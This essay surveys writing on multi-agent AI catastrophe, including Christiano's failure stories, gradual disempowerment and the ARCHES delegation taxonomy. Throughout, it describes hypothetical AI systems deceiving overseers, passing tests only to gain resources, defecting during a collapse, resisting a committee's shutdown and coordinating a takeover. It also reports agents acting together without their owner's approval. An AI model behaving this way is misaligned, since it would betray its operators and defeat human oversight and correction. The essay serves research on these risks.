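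The investor may still notice the smell. Christiano expected people to cope for a while by spotting such failures and choosing better measures. She could install sensors and reward the adviser for clean readings, but the adviser might then clean only the water around the sensors. She could hire a second AI to audit the first, but if she judges the auditor by how reassured she feels, it may learn to reassure her whether or not the water is clean. Eventually choosing good measures becomes too complicated for her, and she leaves that to trial and error as well.

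By this stage she also faces resistance from other people's AI. If she campaigns for a law against misleading advisers, she competes with lobbying systems that are scored on how well they protect the advisers' profits. Christiano imagined "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" working against any large reform. The investor still owns her shares, and her wealth on paper keeps growing, but she can't use it to get the river cleaned.

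There may never be a moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong. They would really be getting richer for a while, and intellectuals could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

One reader expected that people would solve this problem by default, using AI to improve their own reasoning. That would help the investor only if the AI she consulted was trying to inform her rather than merely please her. Another reader asked why AI would make matters worse, since human organisations already chase easy measures. Christiano replied that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, not a necessary feature of AI.

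### Systems that seek influence

In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training may not remove them, because they have good reason to perform well. People give more work to systems that do. Christiano did not know how often developers would produce such systems. He worried that many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. But developers improve systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to benefit from faking it.

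Suppose the investor's new adviser wants to control as much money as possible. It cleans the river properly, because satisfied clients give it more to manage. The investor tests it by leaving a small sum where the adviser could steal it, and the adviser doesn't. If she then moves money to whichever advisers pass the test, passing becomes the best way to get money. An AI monitor could help if it could outthink the adviser, but the monitor might also be an influence-seeker.

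Some systems would misbehave early. Christiano gives the example of an automated company that takes the money and runs. But if people fix these small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into making larger changes.

The disaster comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one failure sets off others. The essay has no numbers, but a simple calculation shows why dependence matters. If each failure causes 0.5 further failures on average, a single failure leads to about two in all. At 0.9, it leads to about ten. Above 1, failures can go on spreading until few systems are left to fail.

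During such a collapse, the adviser no longer gains by pleasing the investor, so it keeps her money. Generals might find that automated forces ignore their orders. Ordinary accidents can also cause great destruction, but after this kind of collapse the influence-seeking systems would remain, and people would probably be unable to remove them. Christiano thought the same loss of control could happen legally and without violence.

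Richard Ngo, who had also criticised Drexler's AI services model, questioned whether a sudden collapse would happen. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police the others. He said every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but this is unlikely unless they can coordinate. The computer engineer Wei Dai answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination. Ngo thought AI systems could coordinate a catastrophe fairly easily if each were as powerful as a country, but not if each were only as powerful as a company.

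The essay does not settle this disagreement. It never specifies how well the AIs would have to cooperate, or whether they would need to control armies or power grids before people lost the ability to recover.

### Do the stories need many people and many machines?

Both of Christiano's stories involve many stakeholders and many AI systems. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* begins its summary of his essay with "many agentic AI systems" that people deploy ever more widely, for example to run companies and enforce the law. No single system is responsible for the failure. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

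But three of Christiano's remarks suggest that the failures he describes don't require many people or many machines. He calls these failures the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", which means failing to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. A single operator with a single AI could have that problem. He adds that in a fast enough takeoff, basically the same problems would occur inside one AI lab. He also writes that influence-seeking is a concern whether the reasoning happens "within a single computer" or across an economy of interacting agents.

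In the first story, one investor and one adviser are enough for the deception. The number of people using AI matters when the investor tries to correct it. If nobody else had AI, she could switch the adviser off and lose only its advice. Among rivals, each person or country that switches off its AI loses ground to those that don't. A world government would escape this pressure, though it would still have to notice the problem while its own reports looked excellent. The number of competing human groups is the main obstacle to correction, and those groups could all be using copies of the same AI.

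In the second story, the number of AI systems matters less to how the danger begins. Afterwards, having more systems can raise or lower the risk. It gives an influence-seeking system more places to start gaining influence. But many separate systems have to fail at roughly the same time, whereas a single system doesn't need to coordinate with others. Having many systems protects people less if most of them are copies of one model, as in the case Drexler's critics raised.

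Christiano has since written that he thinks the first kind of failure would become permanent mainly through the second, power-seeking by misaligned AI. If so, the lasting harm in the first story depends largely on a kind of failure in which the number of people and machines matters less than it does in the first.

### Mergers and robot armies

Dai described several other ways AI could go wrong, including one in which many AIs become one. AIs might escape the coordination costs that limit human firms by merging their goals and becoming clones of one another, like the members of Shulman's superorganisms. Some countries might ban such mergers, but others might allow them for a competitive advantage, until a single AI ran their whole economy. That AI might eventually gain a decisive advantage over humanity and turn on it.

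Christiano thought this would make the risks he described worse without changing their broad outline. Dai doubted that the distinction was clear and worried that readers would remember one vivid story and forget the other risks.

That June, Dai (2019) developed the argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* so that it no longer depended on AIs merging. He wrote that a company could make the same savings by staffing itself with copies of one AI, all loyal to its chief executive.

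Suppose each of a firm's n workers adds $100,000 of output a year, and supervision and office politics cost $50 × n². Net output is highest at 1,000 workers. If AI workers cut the cost to 50 cents × n², the best size is 100,000. If they eliminate the cost, this limit on size disappears. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything. He therefore thought some countries would nationalise their industries, hand them to one AI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

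This would give a country one stakeholder and, depending on how we count copies, one AI system or millions. The world might still have more than one top-level power, because rival countries could reorganise in the same way. Hanson's reply to Shulman applies here too, since workers who share every value can still coordinate badly.

Shulman objected that the way Christiano told the story misled readers into imagining a loss of control in which no robot army seized anything. He cited a Vox article that described the first part of the story as human irrelevance but not quite extinction, and that treated "influence" as influence over people.

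Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to the second part, and said he had always counted control of the military as a central example of influence. He had played armies down because he expected people to lose control before robots could defeat a united humanity, and stressing a clean war between the two might make unity look like a solution.

He disagreed about the first part. He expected developers to manage at least the simple task of building AI that doesn't kill people, for instance by training it to bring about scenes that people would find acceptable on video. The videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. He also conceded that this stage could be short, with a robot takeover perhaps a year later.

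Shulman thought such halfway worlds were unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, and people who had lost that ability would eventually lose almost everything. He could imagine one exception, a multipolar world in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army still obeyed the Japanese.

His complaint also affects how many AI systems to count. If the struggle ends in force, the systems that matter most are those that control armed forces, and a world with millions of AI advisers might have only a few dozen such systems.

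### Danger in the incentives

A month before Christiano's essay, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people usually sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone means harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They added a structural perspective, looking at how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it.

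Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest testing for structural risk by imagining that one participant behaves differently. If a careful engineer would have prevented the harm, it makes sense to look for an accident. But in many situations, changing one participant's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set the snow moving.

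They apply the idea to a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

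The crash fits the avalanche comparison only partly, because leaving the brake enabled would have prevented it. A harmful incentive and a blameworthy decision can occur together. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Shah wrote that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Calling the Uber crash structural in that sense would be too generous.

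In their nuclear example, AI helps one state track another's missile submarines. The second state might then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses the means to retaliate. The resulting war could be fought without any autonomous weapons. This danger requires at least two rival states but hardly depends on the number of AI systems, since one good tracking program might be enough.

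Christiano mentions such pressure when he writes that countries will fall behind if they slow down, but most of his essay concerns what goes wrong inside AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain why a well-meaning government that understood the danger might continue anyway. Regulators can change the incentives for everyone in a country at once, but no authority can do this for all countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe still take some hope from arms control agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* equates one version of their idea with Critch's later concept of a "robust agent-agnostic process".

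### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) combined these two lines of argument and dropped Christiano's condition about intent alignment. It argued that humanity could lose control even if each AI did what its operators asked and no AI schemed for power. Krueger co-wrote both this paper and ARCHES, which had already mentioned economic displacement.

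Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people partly because people control them deliberately, as voters and customers, and partly because societies need people to function. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

| | Deliberate control | Why it needs people | How AI could remove the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, choice of employer | Workers receive about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of it | Firms replace workers, who then have less to spend |
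| Culture | Education, criticism, moderation | Ideas that destroy the communities holding them tend to disappear too | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas without human hosts |
| States | Elections, public consultations | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders | AI pays the taxes and does the policing |

The investor's river shows how this differs from Christiano's story. Suppose her adviser is now perfectly honest and tells her that the river is still filthy because of factories upstream. She and her neighbours complain to the government. But the government gets most of its taxes from automated factories and no longer needs the neighbours as workers or soldiers, so it has little reason to listen.

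Using one part of society to repair another can make the problem worse. If the government taxes the factories and pays everyone an income, people escape poverty but come to depend on a state that doesn't need them. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. Absolute disempowerment might follow if AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy.

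The number of stakeholders matters more here than in Christiano's essay. Even if each firm's AI serves it faithfully, competition can push all the firms to replace workers and loosen supervision. Regulators in one country can slow the process, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies might then be in the countries whose people had lost the most influence. They treat limits on AI as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

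Kulveit and colleagues' argument that most people would lose control is stronger than their argument that everyone would. If every AI does what some human wants, some humans are still in charge, and the result looks more like rule by a few owners than the disempowerment of humanity. To fill this gap, they suggest that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to oversee, and that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. But an owner whose AI was trying to help could ask it which decisions she ought to keep. To show that she would lose control as well, they need either competition so fierce that keeping any decision would ruin her, or AI that no longer serves her, which reintroduces Christiano's condition.

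### Evidence and replies up to 2026

The best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and need little from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that governments that don't have to tax their people become more independent of them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

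Saudi Arabia supports only the political half of that argument. Its citizens pay no income tax on their salaries and can't vote their rulers out, but it is a high-income country. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and remains one. So oil may do more to protect governments that already resist pressure than to destroy democracies that already work.

*Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. Acting early makes sense if voters will have less influence later. But a state that lived mainly on a token tax would itself be a rentier state, dependent on AI revenue rather than on its citizens, which is the shift Kulveit and colleagues warn about. The tax would need to come with separate protection for citizens' political power.

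The evidence about culture is thinner. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. Users could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in another company's model with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues offer this as an early example of a cultural pattern that machines help reproduce, and they acknowledge that it did little harm.

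*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole process starts in culture, where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The research is less clear. Around the 2020 American election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no detectable change in political polarisation. A three-month experiment on individuals could miss slow changes across a whole society, but it doesn't support a confident claim that such changes have occurred.

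*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before AI replaces them. If those teams' work is cheaper or better but departs from the values of human-only teams, the departure can spread while people still hold the jobs. If so, the number of humans left in a firm or ministry would not measure how much influence they have.

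*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers giving AI agents a corporate form, the "A-corp". One objection is that this would speed up disempowerment. The paper replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere with or without A-corps, and that protection against other kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. This is a fair reply about income, but it is less reassuring about politics, because the companies that profit from automation may also have the most money to spend on lobbying.

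*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk that no single agent causes. In the main pathway it describes, widespread use of AI leads to lost jobs, and then people can't afford to live. The multi-agent label fits the way most writers tell the story, but one company with a monopoly on AI could produce the same sequence.

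*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues does depend on AI surpassing people in almost every role. If progress stopped when machines could do half of all jobs, employers and governments would still need the people who did the rest. Mass unemployment might interrupt progress by provoking bans or shrinking the market for what AI produces. Rivalry between states makes a lasting halt less likely, though still possible.

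Permanence is the hardest part to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that depending on AI need not lead to disempowerment, and reserves the word "permanent" for cases in which people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of recovering it. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that past tyrannies always needed people, so earlier recoveries offer little comfort. That is a good reason not to rely on history, but it also means that history can't show whether people could still change a society that no longer needed them.

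## Did earlier writers confuse the number of AIs with the number of controllers?

Christiano's stories contain many people and many machines, while Yudkowsky's fast takeoff has one project and one AI. These examples might suggest that early writers assumed the number of AIs was the same as the number of people controlling them. That assumption would have been a mistake, because neither number determines the other or the number of dominant powers.

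### Eight possible arrangements

Each of the three counts can be one or many, which gives eight combinations. In the table, the counts of stakeholders and AI systems are for one particular arrangement, while the count of top-level powers is for the whole world.

| Stakeholders | AI systems | Top-level powers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | One | A world dictator relies on a single AI |
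| One | One | Many | A hospital in a world of sovereign states has one AI that schedules operations |
| One | Many | One | A world dictator commands a million AIs |
| One | Many | Many | A shipping company in a world of sovereign states runs 10,000 separate robots |
| Many | One | One | The provinces of a world republic share one AI, and each sends it orders |
| Many | One | Many | A treaty body lets thirty sovereign states each direct one AI that searches for secret nuclear tests |
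| Many | Many | One | The citizens of a world republic each direct an AI of their own |
| Many | Many | Many | Rival companies and governments each run their own AIs |

Some of these arrangements are stable only because the AI is weak. The hospital's AI has no effect on who governs the world. But if the shipping company's robots could defeat any army, the states would stay sovereign only as long as the company chose not to use them that way. The treaty body could survive a much more powerful AI if each member could veto any use of the AI against itself.

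### What the earlier framings counted

The next table applies the same counts to the earlier framings. "Open" means that the framing allows either one or many.

| Framing | Stakeholders | AI systems | Top-level powers | Count that does most to create the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Open | None needed | One | Powers: no outsider can correct a bad singleton |
| One-project takeoff | Open, within one project | One | One at the end | Powers: nobody can stop an AI with bad goals |
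| Race model | Many teams | One that matters | Not in the model | Stakeholders: more teams usually means more risk |
| CEV | The programmers, then nobody | One | One, or close to it | Powers: nobody could undo a mistake |
| Emulation economy | Many | Billions or trillions, if ems count as AI | Many | AI systems: cheap copies push wages down |
| Bostrom's multipolar chapter | Open | Many | Many | Powers: nobody can limit copying worldwide |
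| AI services (CAIS) | Open | Many | Open | Stakeholders: people may use services against one another |
| Gradual failure | Many | Many | Many | Stakeholders: rivals can't afford to slow down |

Surprisingly, the number of AI systems is the main source of danger in only one row, the emulation economy. Even there, wages fall to the cost of hardware only if competing owners undercut one another. In Drexler's model, more AI systems can make people safer, because independent systems can expose one another's mistakes.

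The CEV row is odd because it shows that an AI can have billions of intended beneficiaries and no stakeholders in the ARCHES sense.

### What the earlier texts say

Critch and Krueger wrote that technical research on catastrophic risk had concentrated on one person delegating to one system, perhaps because that case is simpler. This complaint is narrower than a charge of confusion, because a researcher can study that case without claiming that the world will contain only one AI and one controller.

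Bostrom's 2005 definition of a singleton is the best evidence against the charge of confusion. It counts decision-making agencies at the highest level, and four of his six examples need no AI. He kept this meaning in *Superintelligence*, where the possible singletons include a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, a set of global norms with effective enforcement, and an alien overlord.

In the same chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separately asks whether one project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton, and "how many people's desires would be controlling its design". The last question, published six years before ARCHES, is close to a count of stakeholders.

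Bostrom's wording is sometimes looser than his definitions. He opens the chapter by asking whether there will be "one superintelligent power or many", which combines the machine and the power. On the next page he considers what would happen if the "frontrunner" were an AI system, although until then he had used the word for a project. A reader who remembered only these passages could easily think that counting AIs and counting powers were the same thing.

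Other early writers had to distinguish the number of AIs from the number of controllers. Yudkowsky proposed one AI for the whole of humanity, and Hanson imagined trillions of minds copied from at most about a thousand people. Neither idea would make sense if each AI needed its own person behind it.

The race model is less clear, because it allows only one AI per team. This is a reasonable simplification, since Armstrong and colleagues were asking how much safety the teams would give up to win.

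### How the words changed

This confusion is easier to find in later writing. The LessWrong entry on singletons, last updated in September 2020, still follows Bostrom and says that either an AI or a world government with mind control and surveillance technology could form a singleton. The EA Forum entry lists global democracy and global totalitarianism as possible forms, and its definition does not mention AI.

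The meaning of "multipolar" changed more. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, defines a multipolar scenario as one "where no single AI or agent takes over the world" in its entry *Multipolar Scenarios*, last updated in December 2024. The words "or agent" help because they exclude a world taken over by a dictator with a million AIs.

But this definition differs from Bostrom's when nations unite voluntarily. If every country joined a world republic by consent, no AI or agent would have taken over the world, so the scenario would count as multipolar. Bostrom would call the republic a singleton because no other power would outrank or rival it.

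In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft that came after the 2020 taxonomy, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein classify outcomes only by the number of AIs. They call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do.

Other writers use the same words to count countries. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls an outcome unipolar when one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. Under this definition, that nation could run any number of AIs.

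*Multipolar AI is Underrated* uses "unipolar" for both one controller and one AI. In one of its unipolar scenarios, AI companies work closely with a government or come under its ownership, so people remain in charge of the AIs, however many there are. In the other, a single AI, an "AGI singleton," escapes control.

However, the phrase "AI singleton" is not always a mistake. In *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on Bostrom's book, Walker uses it for an all-powerful AI. In the same passage he says that the United States could have used its nuclear advantage in the 1940s to create a singleton, so he evidently knows that a singleton need not be a machine.

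These examples show that usage varies, but they are too few to show how many writers are confused. A writer who calls a world of many AIs "multipolar" may still know who owns them.

### When counting AIs is enough

In some scenarios, the number of AIs equals the number of top-level powers. If one AI surpasses every rival and then acts on its own goals, it is the only top-level power. A writer who expects this kind of takeoff can use "one AI" as shorthand for "one power" with little loss of accuracy.

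Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a defence against the charge of confusing the number of AIs with the number of controllers. They define the AIs in their argument as strategic and power-seeking, and they assume that such AIs would shape the future more or less exclusively. On those assumptions, each surviving AI would hold power of its own.

They also offer a model of when only one AI survives. The first AI tries to disable all potential rivals, and the second tries to prepare a defence before the attack comes. The model has four amounts of time:

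- TT is how long each AI takes to complete its takeoff.
- LT is how far the second AI lags behind the first.
- AT is how long the first AI takes to prepare and carry out an attack.
- DT is how long the second AI takes to prepare a defence.

The attack comes at TT + AT, and the defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. TT appears on both sides, so it cancels, and the first AI wins if:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose the second AI lags by 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The second AI would need 63 days to have a defence ready but has only 6, so one AI remains. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the second AI is ready after 18 days and both survive.

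In this model, whether one AI ends up in charge depends on how quick the attack is compared with the lag and the defence. A fast takeoff is not enough by itself, but it could matter indirectly, because an AI that improves very quickly might also prepare an attack very quickly.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attacks will often be quicker, partly because attackers have the advantage in computer security when neither side has spent much on it. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. A defender who spends enough to find all ten is much safer.

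Even when this defence works, and a fast takeoff makes the number of AIs match the number of powers, the number of controllers is still open. The winning AI might pursue its own goals and have no controller, or it might be controlled by one founder or fifty governments.

### Many AIs under one owner

Confusing the number of AIs with the number of controllers can lead writers to infer wrongly that many AIs mean dispersed power. The thought experiment in *The Polarity Problem* shows how this can happen. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only one superintelligence, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of getting one that shares its values. If there are many, about 10 per cent of them should share those values, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think we would probably be safer. They accept that this could be wrong if the AIs fought long wars and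 humans became casualties.

This argument, like Drexler's about collusion, depends on the AIs being independent of one another. If a hundred AIs are copies of five models, and all copies of a model have the same values, the chance that none shares our values is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent.

It also matters who controls the AIs. A law requiring a dominant company to run ten AIs instead of one would leave the company as powerful as before. Splitting the company into ten independently owned firms could disperse its power, even if every firm kept a copy of the same AI.

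### One AI with many beneficiaries

The opposite mistake is to infer that a single AI must have a single controller. Suppose two countries share a river, and one AI operates the upstream dam. A treaty requires it to send 40 per cent of the water downstream, and both governments can inspect its settings and stop it from breaking the treaty. The AI has two stakeholders, the governments, and benefits the people of both countries.

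If the countries replaced their jointly controlled AI with one AI each, the upstream country's AI would control the dam and could keep the water. The downstream country would have its own AI but would no longer share control of the dam.

A single stakeholder can also direct an AI for the benefit of many people. A medical charity might use one AI to send vaccines wherever they would save the most lives. The patients would be affected but would not be stakeholders, so they would have no say if the charity changed its mind. Who benefits from an AI is therefore a separate question from who can direct it.

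### Copies sold to rivals

AI systems and stakeholders are harder to count when the machines are copies of the same model. Suppose a company sells one model to two armies that are at war. There are two stakeholders, because each army directs its own copy. There are also two AI systems by the test of operational separation, because the copies run on different computers with little or no connection between them.

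In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman assumes that agents with the same utility function, meaning the same ranking of all outcomes, will coordinate so well that we can treat them as one agent. But identical code does not guarantee this. If a chess program plays against a copy of itself, each copy tries to make its own side win. Similarly, if two opposing armies use copies of the same AI, both copies might be instructed to "defend your country" and therefore fight each other.

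For other purposes, the two copies behave like one system. An enemy who discovers an input that disables the model can use it against both armies' copies. The copies might also cooperate if training had given both a hidden aim that did not depend on which army owned them.

*How to Count AIs* makes a similar point with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. But if each twin is equally happy when either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty keeps committing crimes, so the law has to punish both as if they were one person.

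In their paper, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to the human responsible, from "thick" identity, which divides AIs into units with stable, coherent goals. Counting thin identities is closer to counting stakeholders, and counting thick identities is closer to counting AI systems.

Their example is a household that asks its AI assistant for faster internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with AIs from other companies, and someone's AI uses a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one AI or eighteen. The police could trace every action to the household and still not know which AI would change its behaviour if a court imposed a penalty.

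*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in counting individual AIs. Developers can copy a system or split it into several versions, and the same hardware can run separate models. Counting all the systems' computations instead avoids deciding where one AI ends and another begins, but it requires good estimates of how heavily the hardware is used and some idea of what the totals mean. For questions about power, each owner's share of computing may be more informative than the number of AIs.

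### AIs that merge

Suppose two rival countries each direct their own AI, and the two AIs merge into one that enforces a peace treaty. The number of AI systems falls from two to one. There are still two stakeholders as long as both governments can give the new AI instructions, and two top-level powers as long as either country can leave. If the AI later becomes able to stop either from leaving, there may be only one top-level power.

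Systems can also begin to act together without their owner's approval. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that hundreds of one company's supposedly isolated agents communicated and acted together in July 2026.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a legal way to draw boundaries between such systems. An AI-run corporation, or A-corp, would own money and computing power, and a secure digital certificate would authorise its actions. Its AI managers would have a reason to give important permissions only to AIs with the same goals, because others might waste or steal the money. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go out of business, so over time each surviving A-corp should come to act like one agent, however many copies it contained.

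This would work less well if several A-corps shared one set of goals. If a thousand of them cared only about their combined wealth, they could behave like the second pair of twins, with one passing its money to the others and then taking the legal blame. Regulators would be dealing with a thousand registered companies that were perhaps a single agent.

### An AI that serves no one

All eight combinations assume at least one stakeholder, but an AI can have none. Suppose a company goes bankrupt and its customer-service AI keeps running on a prepaid server. This case has no stakeholders, one AI system and many top-level powers, and the AI is mostly a nuisance. If the AI were too powerful for anyone to stop, there would be one top-level power, and humanity might have no future. Critch and Krueger observe that some machines, such as the internet, already have no owner and are hard to shut down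 by legitimate means.

Legal ownership does not settle the number of stakeholders either. A company might own an AI and send it orders every day while the AI ignores them. The AI would then legally have one stakeholder, but nobody would be directing it. Counting stakeholders also doesn't distinguish this AI from a successful CEV, which would take no orders from living people either.

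## What the 2020 taxonomy added, and what it left out

When Critch and Krueger complained that research had concentrated on one person delegating to one AI system, they were criticizing technical research agendas, which list open problems for computer scientists. They were not trying to correct Bostrom, Hanson or Yudkowsky. Their citations support this reading.

### What ARCHES cites, and what it omits

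| Writer | What ARCHES cites | What its main text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | *Superintelligence*, on very capable AI, paperclip-making machines and races; papers on existential risk and dangerous information | The essay on the singleton |
| Hanson | *The Age of Em*, on what counts as human | The essay on uploads; the takeoff debate |
| Yudkowsky | A 2008 paper on AI and global risk; a 2013 paper on AIs that build other AIs | CEV; the takeoff debate |
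| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | The race model, on why competition makes disaster likelier | |
| Christiano | Work on learning from human feedback and on breaking hard questions into parts | *What failure looks like* |
| Drexler | Nothing | AI services |

Of these works, only *Superintelligence* and the race model support a point about competing human groups. Critch and Krueger never use the word "singleton", and they explain why they don't start from superintelligence. They thought Bostrom's case for an unstoppable AI assumed something close to a rational agent. They also wanted to cover AI that copies itself too fast for anyone to intervene. Such an AI need not be smarter than people, just as a virus can kill an animal without being smarter than it.

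Missing citations are weak evidence about influence, because ideas exchanged in conversation don't show up in a reference list. In its acknowledgements, ARCHES thanks Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, for conversations of at least three hours each. The idea of many machines interacting was also old by then. Critch and Krueger quote Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would "converse with each other to sharpen their wits" and eventually take control.

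In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said that *Superintelligence* was literature on existential risk but not a research agenda. The technical agendas proposed research without keeping extinction in mind. He suggested reading one of them, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous, and said it still makes perfect sense because it deals with problems such as robots tipping over vases.

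Critch and Krueger compare their work with five agendas published between 2014 and 2018. They say four of these do not directly address AI that serves several stakeholders, but that the law and ethics section of the fifth, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), could count as addressing it.

### Two numbers that vary separately

Of the earlier writers, Bostrom came closest to this taxonomy. In *Superintelligence*, he raised the number of AIs and the number of controllers as separate questions, but he did not lay out the combinations. Critch and Krueger did, and sorted their twenty-nine research directions into them. They also divided the directions into work on understanding AI, instructing it and controlling it.

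| Kind of delegation | Understanding | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single: one stakeholder, one AI system | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi: one stakeholder, many systems | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single: many stakeholders, one system | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi: many stakeholders, many systems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Their own list leans towards the case of one AI serving one person, which they thought others had overstudied. They regarded it as a foundation, because more complicated arrangements are unlikely to go well if nobody can make this one work.

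They found no research ready to start on controlling many AIs that serve one person, but they explain why the problem is hard. One doctor can safely take a day off sick, but all the doctors in a hospital can't do so on the same day. Shutting down most of a group can also be dangerous, as it would be if pilots took off while the air traffic controllers were on strike. A safe way to switch off one AI may therefore be unsafe for a thousand AIs at once.

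### Stakeholders who disagree

Yudkowsky wanted his CEV to serve billions of people, but they could not give it orders. Critch and Russell's robot, which divides a cake between Alice and Bob, is a closer predecessor to the 2020 taxonomy. Critch and Krueger cite that work and add the practical questions of running an AI by committee.

Suppose a committee from five governments oversees an AI that manages a shared power grid, and one member suspects the AI has gone wrong. If the AI finds out that she wants to propose a shutdown, it might make shutdown harder before the others have voted. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest research on AI that ignores a committee's private discussions even if it accidentally sees them, and on AI that can predict what the committee would decide after a longer meeting. They acknowledge that these aims conflict.

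The committee also needs a rule for who can order a shutdown. Suppose each member, judging independently, has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a real danger and a 2 per cent chance each year of raising a false alarm.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance per year of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can shut the AI down | 99% | About 10% |
| All five must agree | About 8% | Almost zero |

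Cutting off the electricity by mistake could kill people, so neither rule is obviously right. Critch and Krueger allow that different systems may need different rules. They also hope that if several groups could control one AI together, they would have less reason to race, the danger Armstrong and colleagues had modelled.

### Delegation instead of an outcome

"Singleton" and "multipolar" describe how the world is arranged. Delegation is a relation between people and machines, and we can study and improve it before anyone knows which arrangement will follow. Bostrom's two principal-agent problems are the closest earlier account of delegation. Wiener also warned in 1960 about giving our purposes to a machine whose operation we can't interrupt in time.

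Critch and Krueger preferred delegation to alignment as an organising idea partly because it is unclear what it means for a group of AIs to be aligned. Each AI might serve its own stakeholder faithfully while the group causes harm. Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to trading programs used by competing firms. Someone who studied only one program and its owner could miss that danger.

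### How one arrangement becomes another

In their multiplicity thesis, Critch and Krueger argue that soon after one stakeholder can delegate well to one powerful AI, there will probably be incentives to increase the number of stakeholders, systems or both. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the AI. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival researchers will want to build their own.

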